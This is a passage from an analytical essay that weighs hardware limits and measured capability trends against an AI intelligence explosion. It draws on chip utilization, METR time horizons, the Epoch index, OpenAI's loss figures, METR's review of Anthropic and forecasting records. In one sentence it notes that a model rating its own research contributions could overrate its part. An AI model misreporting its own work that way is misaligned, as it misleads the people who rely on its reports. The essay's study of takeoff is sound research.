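Limits on chips, power and factories are a weaker objection to a sudden increase in one project's computing power, because a lab can reassign chips it already has. Sequoia Capital's interview *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan* notes that running models now takes more computing than training them. A lab that moved even half of the chips that serve its customers to research could multiply its research computing in a day, but it would lose a lot of revenue.

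### Fu's reply: the chips are badly used

Fu accepts that hardware has limits but thinks AI is nowhere near them. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the calculations their chips could theoretically perform, and that companies often use less than 10 percent when they run finished models. He also calls today's models a lagging indicator because developers trained them on older hardware, so they don't yet reflect the newest clusters, which have 100,000 or more chips.

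The gain available from utilization alone is easy to calculate.

| Utilization now | Gain at 40% | Gain at 60% | Theoretical limit at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 times | 12 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 4 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 20% | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 37% | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

The last row matters because estimates of current utilization differ. A calculation on BestHub, a site for programmers, put DeepSeek-V3, one of Fu's examples, at 36 to 39 percent of its chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers. But DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilization measured against that peak is 18 to 20 percent. So Fu's figure is reasonable only if engineers can move nearly everything to 8 bits. Some labs may have much more to gain, as Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing* (2026) suggests that xAI's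 utilization could be below 10 percent.

The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- or fivefold a year. Tripling the useful output of chips that now run at 20 percent of their peak would equal eight to ten months of that growth. The gain could not be repeated, because a second tripling would take the chips past 100 percent.

Fu has claimed more than this. HumanX's *Building for compute that doesn’t exist yet (but almost does)*, the description of a conference session that his employer sponsored, quotes him as seeing up to 100 times the computing power that today's models used. It lists clusters 10 times as large, chips 2 to 3 times as fast and efficiency gains of at least threefold. With a threefold efficiency gain, these multiply to between 60 and 90. Only the efficiency gain comes from using existing chips better. The rest depends on factories and power stations,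 which limit how quickly hardware can expand. His reply is good evidence against an imminent limit, but it doesn't show that capability could jump without new hardware.

There is some historical evidence that experts underestimate the slack. Together AI (2026) recounts that in 2022 specialists thought they had optimized attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Fu, Tri Dao and their colleagues then published FlashAttention, which reorganized the calculation so that far less data moved to and from main memory. With it, a small language model trained about three times as fast on the same chips. The account comes from a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the method is now widely used.

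Well-funded labs may leave waste in place because removing it takes time they would rather spend on a better model. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask argues that a lab may rationally ignore $90 million of waste if doing so gets it to the top of the rankings sooner. AI agents that could do this work cheaply would change that calculation. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents had already become useful for writing GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss" of programming. If so, AI could quickly achieve much of the remaining threefold gain, but that burst of progress would be too small to count as a discontinuity of ten years or more.

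### What other hardware people have said

The best-known hardware skeptic was Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report on the singularity, he said he did not expect one, at least for a long time, and admitted he was not sure why he felt that way. His stated reason was that human evolution had produced much more than intellect, such as the ability to manipulate things with our hands, and he did not argue that transistors would stop shrinking.

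Dally told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction, because people would always decide how much decision-making power to give AI systems. This is a claim about human choices, which his expertise in chips does little to support. It also doesn't address how fast AI capability could jump, because an intelligence explosion could happen under human control.

Other people in the industry expect very rapid progress. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the Kagan interview, Nvidia is improving the performance of whole AI systems tenfold every year. Kagan, who came to Nvidia through the networking company Mellanox, emphasizes the connections between chips, which determine whether a job can use a thousand GPUs or only ten. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models,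 kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. A hundredfold gain would take between six and seven independent doublings. Dettmers would object to the assumption of independence, because he thinks improvements in one field overlap and soon yield less.

Skeptics and optimists often measure different things. A chip designer who looks at one chip sees slow improvement, while someone who sells entire data centers also counts gains from more chips, the network and the software. Even if the performance of whole systems did grow tenfold a year, that would not mean that computation per dollar or per watt grew tenfold too.

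### The brain as a physical limit

Theorists have argued about hardware limits too, usually by comparing chips with the brain. Yudkowsky has argued that the brain uses far more energy than physics requires, so AI could become vastly more efficient than a person. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, replied in 2022 that the brain is close to the practical limit. He argued that the theoretical minimum applies to erasing a single bit, but the brain spends most of its energy sending reliable signals along its wiring, which takes much more energy. Engineers face the same problem when they move data across a chip.

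If Cannell is right, no new design will suddenly make hardware thousands of times more efficient than the brain, which rules out one route to an overnight jump but leaves others. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains and could outcompute a single brain even with much less efficient hardware. Even if the brain's hardware is efficient, people may not learn from experience as efficiently as possible. If Yudkowsky is right, someone still has to build factories for the better hardware, so the eventual limit would be higher but progress over the next few months would be no faster.

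### Better software on a fixed stock of chips

A shortage of chips would not by itself prevent a software explosion, because the theorists' formula, A = R^r, already assumes a fixed stock.

The formula is also consistent with Dettmers's rule that linear progress requires exponential resources. Each doubling of the software level takes more research effort than the last, but progress still accelerates if r is above 1, because the AI workforce grows too. To rule out an explosion, Dettmers would also have to argue either that software has little room left to improve, or that research depends so heavily on computing power for experiments that a larger workforce doesn't help.

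He offers the first of these when he says that the transformer and the software for running it are near their physical optimum. This is plausible for *hardware efficiency*, the share of a chip's possible calculations that do useful work, which can't rise above 100 percent. It is much less plausible for *algorithmic efficiency*, the number of calculations a model needs to reach a given level of performance, because nobody knows the limit there. Cunningham and colleagues cite yearly gains in training efficiency for the largest models from a period when nearly all of those models were transformers. Better data and training methods can raise capability even if the basic design stays the same.

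Dettmers's own work is an example of progress without a better chip. In 2024 he tested an open model with 8 billion parameters on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and it solved almost none. He noticed that it often misspelled the names of functions it was looking for. Matching its requests to the nearest real name raised its score to 7 percent, repairing unfinished commands raised it to 14, and similar fixes raised it to 24, about level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. He could fairly call this filling a gap, since stronger models did not make these mistakes, but a software explosion might consist largely of filling such gaps very quickly.

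The physical argument is stronger when combined with the machine-learning engineers' argument about experiments, because memory bandwidth limits how quickly each run can finish. Better algorithms may also increase the demand for hardware. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that labs respond to efficiency gains by buying more chips, because those gains let them build better models. During an intelligence explosion, labs would want far more chips than factories could supply, so physical limits would affect how far the explosion went even if they did not prevent it from starting.

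### How the forecasts have fared

Dettmers has made such forecasts for over ten years. Dettmers (2015) estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^21 calculations per second, nearly two million times what he considered the practical speed of the fastest supercomputer. He concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century, partly because deep learning needs so much communication between chips that some supercomputers would run it more slowly than a desktop computer.

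Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on “The Singularity Is Nowhere Near”*, argued that Dettmers's estimate was about 50,000 times too high. Dettmers had multiplied the number of connections on each neuron by the number of branches, as though every connection required a separate calculation with every branch. Byrnes thought a simulation could process each connection once and pass on a summary. He also objected to multiplying by 25 to account for the recent past, since a program can store a neuron's current state and update it. His correction would bring the total down to the peak 16-bit speed of about ten B200s, though he did not offer it as his own estimate.

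About 480,000 B200s have a combined peak of 10^21 16-bit calculations per second, which matches Dettmers's original estimate for the brain, and by 2026 companies were building data centers of roughly that size. The chips' practical speed would be lower, which was one of his main points. But AI has become useful with far less computing speed. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 100 tokens a second performs about 20 trillion calculations per second, some fifty million times fewer than his estimate. Dettmers was wrong to assume that a machine must simulate the brain's machinery to have its abilities.

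Around 2020, in a comment on an online forum, Dettmers went further and said that AGI was physically impossible on ordinary computers. He expected chips to reach hard limits "within a couple of years" and thought capability could realistically grow by two more orders of magnitude, plus another one or two from more scalable neural networks. He did not define a unit of capability, so that forecast is hard to score. His prediction about chips can be checked against Nvidia's specifications.

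| | V100 (2017) | B200 (2024) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 125 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 18 times |
| Power | 300 watts | 1,000 watts | 3.3 times |
| 16-bit calculations per joule | 0.42 trillion | 2.25 trillion | 5.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 0.9 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 9 times |
| Calculations per second at the lowest precision suited to AI | 125 trillion (16-bit) | 9,000 trillion (4-bit) | 72 times |

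The gain for a single chip is still within Dettmers's two orders of magnitude, even counting the speedup from 4-bit numbers, but the gain for a whole cluster is larger. In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. If those GPUs were V100s, a cluster of 480,000 B200s would have more than 800 times that supercomputer's peak speed. Dettmers had also predicted that networks between chips would scale too poorly for clusters to grow like this.

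The table also contradicts the claim that performance per cost peaked in 2018. Both chips have specialized matrix circuits, and the 16-bit rows exclude any benefit from lower precision. A V100 cost around $10,000 and a B200 around $30,000 to $40,000, so 16-bit performance per dollar rose roughly fivefold in seven years. Some of that gain came from better memory and packaging, which Dettmers would count as one-off features. But engineers have kept making such improvements. Nvidia says that Rubin, the successor it presented in January 2026, has 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, nearly three times the B200's.

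Moore's law has slowed, but AI has kept advancing because companies compensated with lower-precision arithmetic, specialized circuits and enormous spending on more chips. Transistors per square millimeter rose about fivefold between Nvidia's V100 and B200 chips, while doubling every two years would have given an elevenfold increase. People have announced the end of the law many times. Moore himself argued in a 2003 talk that no exponential lasts forever, though engineers can delay the end, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead in 2022.

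Hardware progress may still end. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argued in 2022 that transistors would stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reached 0.7 nanometers. It forecast that GPUs of the current type would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. The B200 can already do about 80 trillion, so the forecast leaves room for GPUs 1.25 to 12.5 times as fast. Dettmers's latest deadline for scaling, one or two years from December 2025, has not fully passed either.

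Dettmers's record so far suggests that hardware specialists can identify a real limit on one component and still misjudge the whole system. He was right about the growing difficulty of moving data and that the gains from low-precision formats would run out. He was too pessimistic about how many chips companies would buy and connect, and about how much AI could do with far less computing power than a brain appears to use.

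## How fast capability has moved since 2024

Theorists, machine-learning engineers and hardware engineers all make claims about speed that can be partly checked against measurements. Most measures of AI capability have risen roughly twice as fast since 2024 as before. Internal figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a further speed-up in late 2025 or 2026, but the acceleration so far does not amount to an intelligence explosion.

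Suppose an index of capability has been gaining 3 points every half-year. Progress could speed up in different ways. On a *faster steady trend*, the half-yearly gain rises once and then stays at its new level. On an *accelerating trend*, the gain keeps rising, as theorists expect from their feedback loop when the returns to research (r) are above 1. In a *discontinuity*, the index jumps all at once, and the gain afterwards may still be 3 points.

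| Points gained in each half-year | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster steady trend | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 27 |
| Accelerating trend | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 27 |
| Discontinuity | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

All three paths end at the same score, so you can't tell them apart by comparing only the first and last models. You would need many measurements in between, but frontier models come out only every few months.

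### Time horizons

To find a model's time horizon, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

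From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth per year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, or tenfold growth per year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, had already found a doubling time of about 3.5 months and predicted a slowdown that has not yet appeared. The rate has therefore barely changed within 2026, which fits a faster steady trend better than an accelerating one.

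The measurement is weakest for long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set and had estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that results above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the gap affects estimates of growth as well as length.

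### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models tested on several of them, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Older scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI adds new results.

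Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, their best score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Another Epoch AI analysis found a 90 percent acceleration starting in April 2024, before any reasoning model was public, and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons starting in October 2024. With so few models, the estimated date and size of the change depend a lot on the method.

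Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later models' performance. One was a single straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, as the theorists' simplest formula does. The data came from the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks and a machine-learning test called WeirdML.

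On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, which amounts to a one-off jump followed by a faster steady trend. Some accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well. WeirdML, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error.

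The study dates from April 2026, and the newest scores are somewhat higher than a straight line would predict. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) pointed out in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November, was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A line that rose 14 points a year from OpenAI's o1, which scored about 143 in December 2024, would have reached about 169 by then. The extra 5 points equal about four months of progress, which is too little to show that progress has sped up again.

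High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

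In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power, so steady growth in computing power should have led to a slowing decline.

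This is the sharpest change in any of the public figures, but it may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If pretraining had stalled, the old rate of progress was unusually low, which could help explain how a two-year backlog produced nine months of progress equal to more than five years at the old rate. The next year of data should help show whether the cause was a backlog or a feedback loop, because a feedback loop should continue after a backlog would have run out.

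Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. OpenAI's figures could therefore understate progress in 2024 and overstate how suddenly it sped up in 2026. Jared Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but warns that using it to set limits on AI development has drawbacks.

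### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff got a much closer look at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and also benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

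METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

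METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. Using that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

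Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

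### Other explanations of Anthropic's speed-up

The assessment is stronger evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up than it is for any particular cause. After it came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts, that progress in OpenAI's models had also sped up about twofold in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company seems to have had one speed-up, and Anthropic's could simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later than it did at OpenAI. This explanation fits the public scores well and accounts for the smaller change across the industry. METR saw evidence that might rule it out but could not publish that evidence.

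Someone looking only at released models could also see a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from unreleased models make the single-jump reading harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) refitted the data and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit well. On that reading, the acceleration is lasting but smaller than METR's main estimate.

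If METR is right about the cause, AI must be multiplying researchers' labor by far more than two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the multiple from the growth in capability, which depends on both software and training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. For total growth to double to four units while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, tripling research output takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she puts the current labor multiple at about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about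 twelve.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that this result rules out the strongest versions of the engineers' argument that slow experiments are a bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labor could at most double research output, which is less than Cotra's central estimate requires. Computing power could still become the limit a little later, which Davidson had always thought more plausible. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

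### How much of the work Anthropic's models do

Anthropic reports that automation of its own work has risen very quickly. In an October 2026 securities filing, it said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

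The code figure is weak evidence of the pace of research. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) listed reasons why progress might not rise in proportion to the amount of code. AI may use more than twice as much code for the same function, and researchers may now write low-value programs they would previously have skipped. In one version of its calculation, which allowed for AI speeding up minor code more than important code, METR estimated the gain in researchers' productivity at only 2.3 to 2.7 times.

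The 26 percent figure is more relevant, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model could overrate its part in a project, and small changes in the definition of "leading" could change the share a lot. Even if the figure is exact, Amdahl's law implies that research would be only 1.35 times as fast if AI did that 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Most of the acceleration METR estimated would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

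### How large a jump the figures imply

AI Impacts calculates the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that an advance represents, minus the years it took. The calculations below apply this method to each measure, so that these figures can be compared with the history of technology. They cover whole periods, most of which include several model releases, so they overstate the size of any single jump.

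| Measure | Change | Time needed at the earlier rate | Time taken | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About 1 hour to 27 hours, March 2025 to November 2026 | 2.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-4o's 127 to o3's 149, May 2024 to April 2025 | 3.7 years | 0.9 years | 2.8 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Nine months at the new rate | 5.3 years | 0.75 years | 4.6 |
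| AECI at Anthropic | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 years | 1 year | 0.9 |

All four are well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Just over half of the trends in its study had a jump that large at some point, but many of the records covered decades or centuries, so the chance of such a jump in any two-year period was much lower. The figures since 2024 are in line with that history. They are weak evidence against an explosion, because an explosion would start as a steepening curve.

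The number of years of progress in a jump also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. Measured in raw hours, the best models' time horizons grew by about one hour in the six years to March 2025. At that rate, the next 26 hours would have taken about 156 years, so the gain would count as a large discontinuity. METR found that exponential growth fitted the early data much better than a straight line, which is a good reason to prefer the 1.1 years in the table. But that fit doesn't show that each doubling increases AI's usefulness for research by the same amount.

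### Why the same figures fit opposed views

People can also read Anthropic's figures in the opposed ways that Toner and colleagues described. Suppose AI really has made researchers ten times as productive and doubled the pace of progress. People who expect AI to take over one research task after another will notice that the pace doubled before AI could make major contributions unaided, and expect a much larger effect once it can. People who reason from Amdahl's law will notice that ten times the labor only doubled the pace, and expect the next tenfold increase to bring less. That next increase would again roughly triple research output if the elasticity were 1, but would add almost nothing if it were well below 1.

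The most useful test would hold the supply of chips fixed and see whether AI research keeps accelerating, but no lab has tried this. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so all the measurements come from a period when hardware was growing rapidly. Davidson warns that some algorithms may only work, or only be discoverable, at ever larger scales, so software progress could slow sharply if hardware stopped growing. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks might narrow the disagreement, but they are among the evidence Anthropic redacted.

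## Whose forecasts came closer

Dated forecasts are a useful test because people can reconcile almost any theory with a measurement after the fact. Since 2022, nearly every group that made dated forecasts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were usually furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Some of the most accurate forecasts of benchmark scores came from people who already expected very fast progress. However, all these forecasts concern the pace of progress so far, and nobody has yet been able to test a forecast of takeoff.

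### What can be scored

Scoring a forecast requires a date and an outcome that other people can check, and a probability helps. An 8 percent chance that AI wins gold at a mathematics contest by 2025 can be scored, while a general belief that AI is overhyped or will transform the world is too vague. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits that he was wrong eleven years earlier to dismiss people who worried about a technology that did not yet exist. They deserve credit for choosing an important subject early, but that doesn't show that they predicted dates accurately.

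Revised forecasts are also hard to score. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The admission in the headline shows that opinion has moved, but it is too early to check the new forecast.

The simplest way to compare two people's forecasts is to divide the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 20 percent chance did twice as well as someone who gave it 10 percent. If it doesn't happen, the relevant probabilities are 80 and 90 percent, and the second person did better by a factor of only 1.125. A single result rarely shows who is the better forecaster, since events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten.

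### The 2022 tournament

Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

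| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 times |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 times |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 times |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 times |

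Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance, but the experts came closer every time. But across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and cautious forecasters do well on such questions.

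Caution also helped with green technology, where the superforecasters and the climate experts both expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but only 0.01 million tonnes were captured. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, yet both groups expected more progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did. That tendency made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate, so the AI experts' better results may not be due entirely to a better understanding of AI.

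Individual participants' forecasts were also no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the extended trend.

The published figures don't compare engineers with theorists, because they put everyone with AI expertise in one group.

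### Milestones in the researcher surveys

The AI Impacts surveys are a better record of what people who publish machine-learning research expected. In the 2016 round, the median respondent thought AI would write good high-school essays by 2026, but language models were doing so by 2023. Respondents were too optimistic about some physical skills. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but in November 2026 the AI researcher Ege Erdil was still predicting that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed within the next year.

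Their largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

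A median date of 2054 is compatible with some chance of success by 2026, so the result doesn't show that every respondent was badly wrong. But it weakens the idea that professional experience keeps people from underestimating AI. These researchers gave their answers three months after the first reasoning models appeared. Many probably thought that solving a famous open problem requires a fundamentally new idea, and skeptics of automated AI research most often doubt that AI can produce such ideas.

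Few others did much better. Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. One exception was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who predicted the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts for 2025

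The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI and the survey's organizers scored them together. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were much closer in outlook to the theorists than the AI Impacts respondents were.

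| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
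| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. RE-Bench is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion because METR designed it to track the automation of AI research. However, its tasks are tidier than real research, and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the survey was open also helped respondents. The model raised the best scores to 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath.

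The forecasters had less success with effects outside the benchmarks. They predicted about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But even threefold growth from there, the top of the range many respondents mentioned, would have brought it to only $19 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

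Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. Some people expect high scores and still put HLMI decades away because they think benchmarks measure little of what an AI needs to do a job. Accurate benchmark forecasts don't help settle this disagreement, which Epoch AI calls a crucial difference between the forecasts of Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

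### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, covers the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table lists some of the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
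| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
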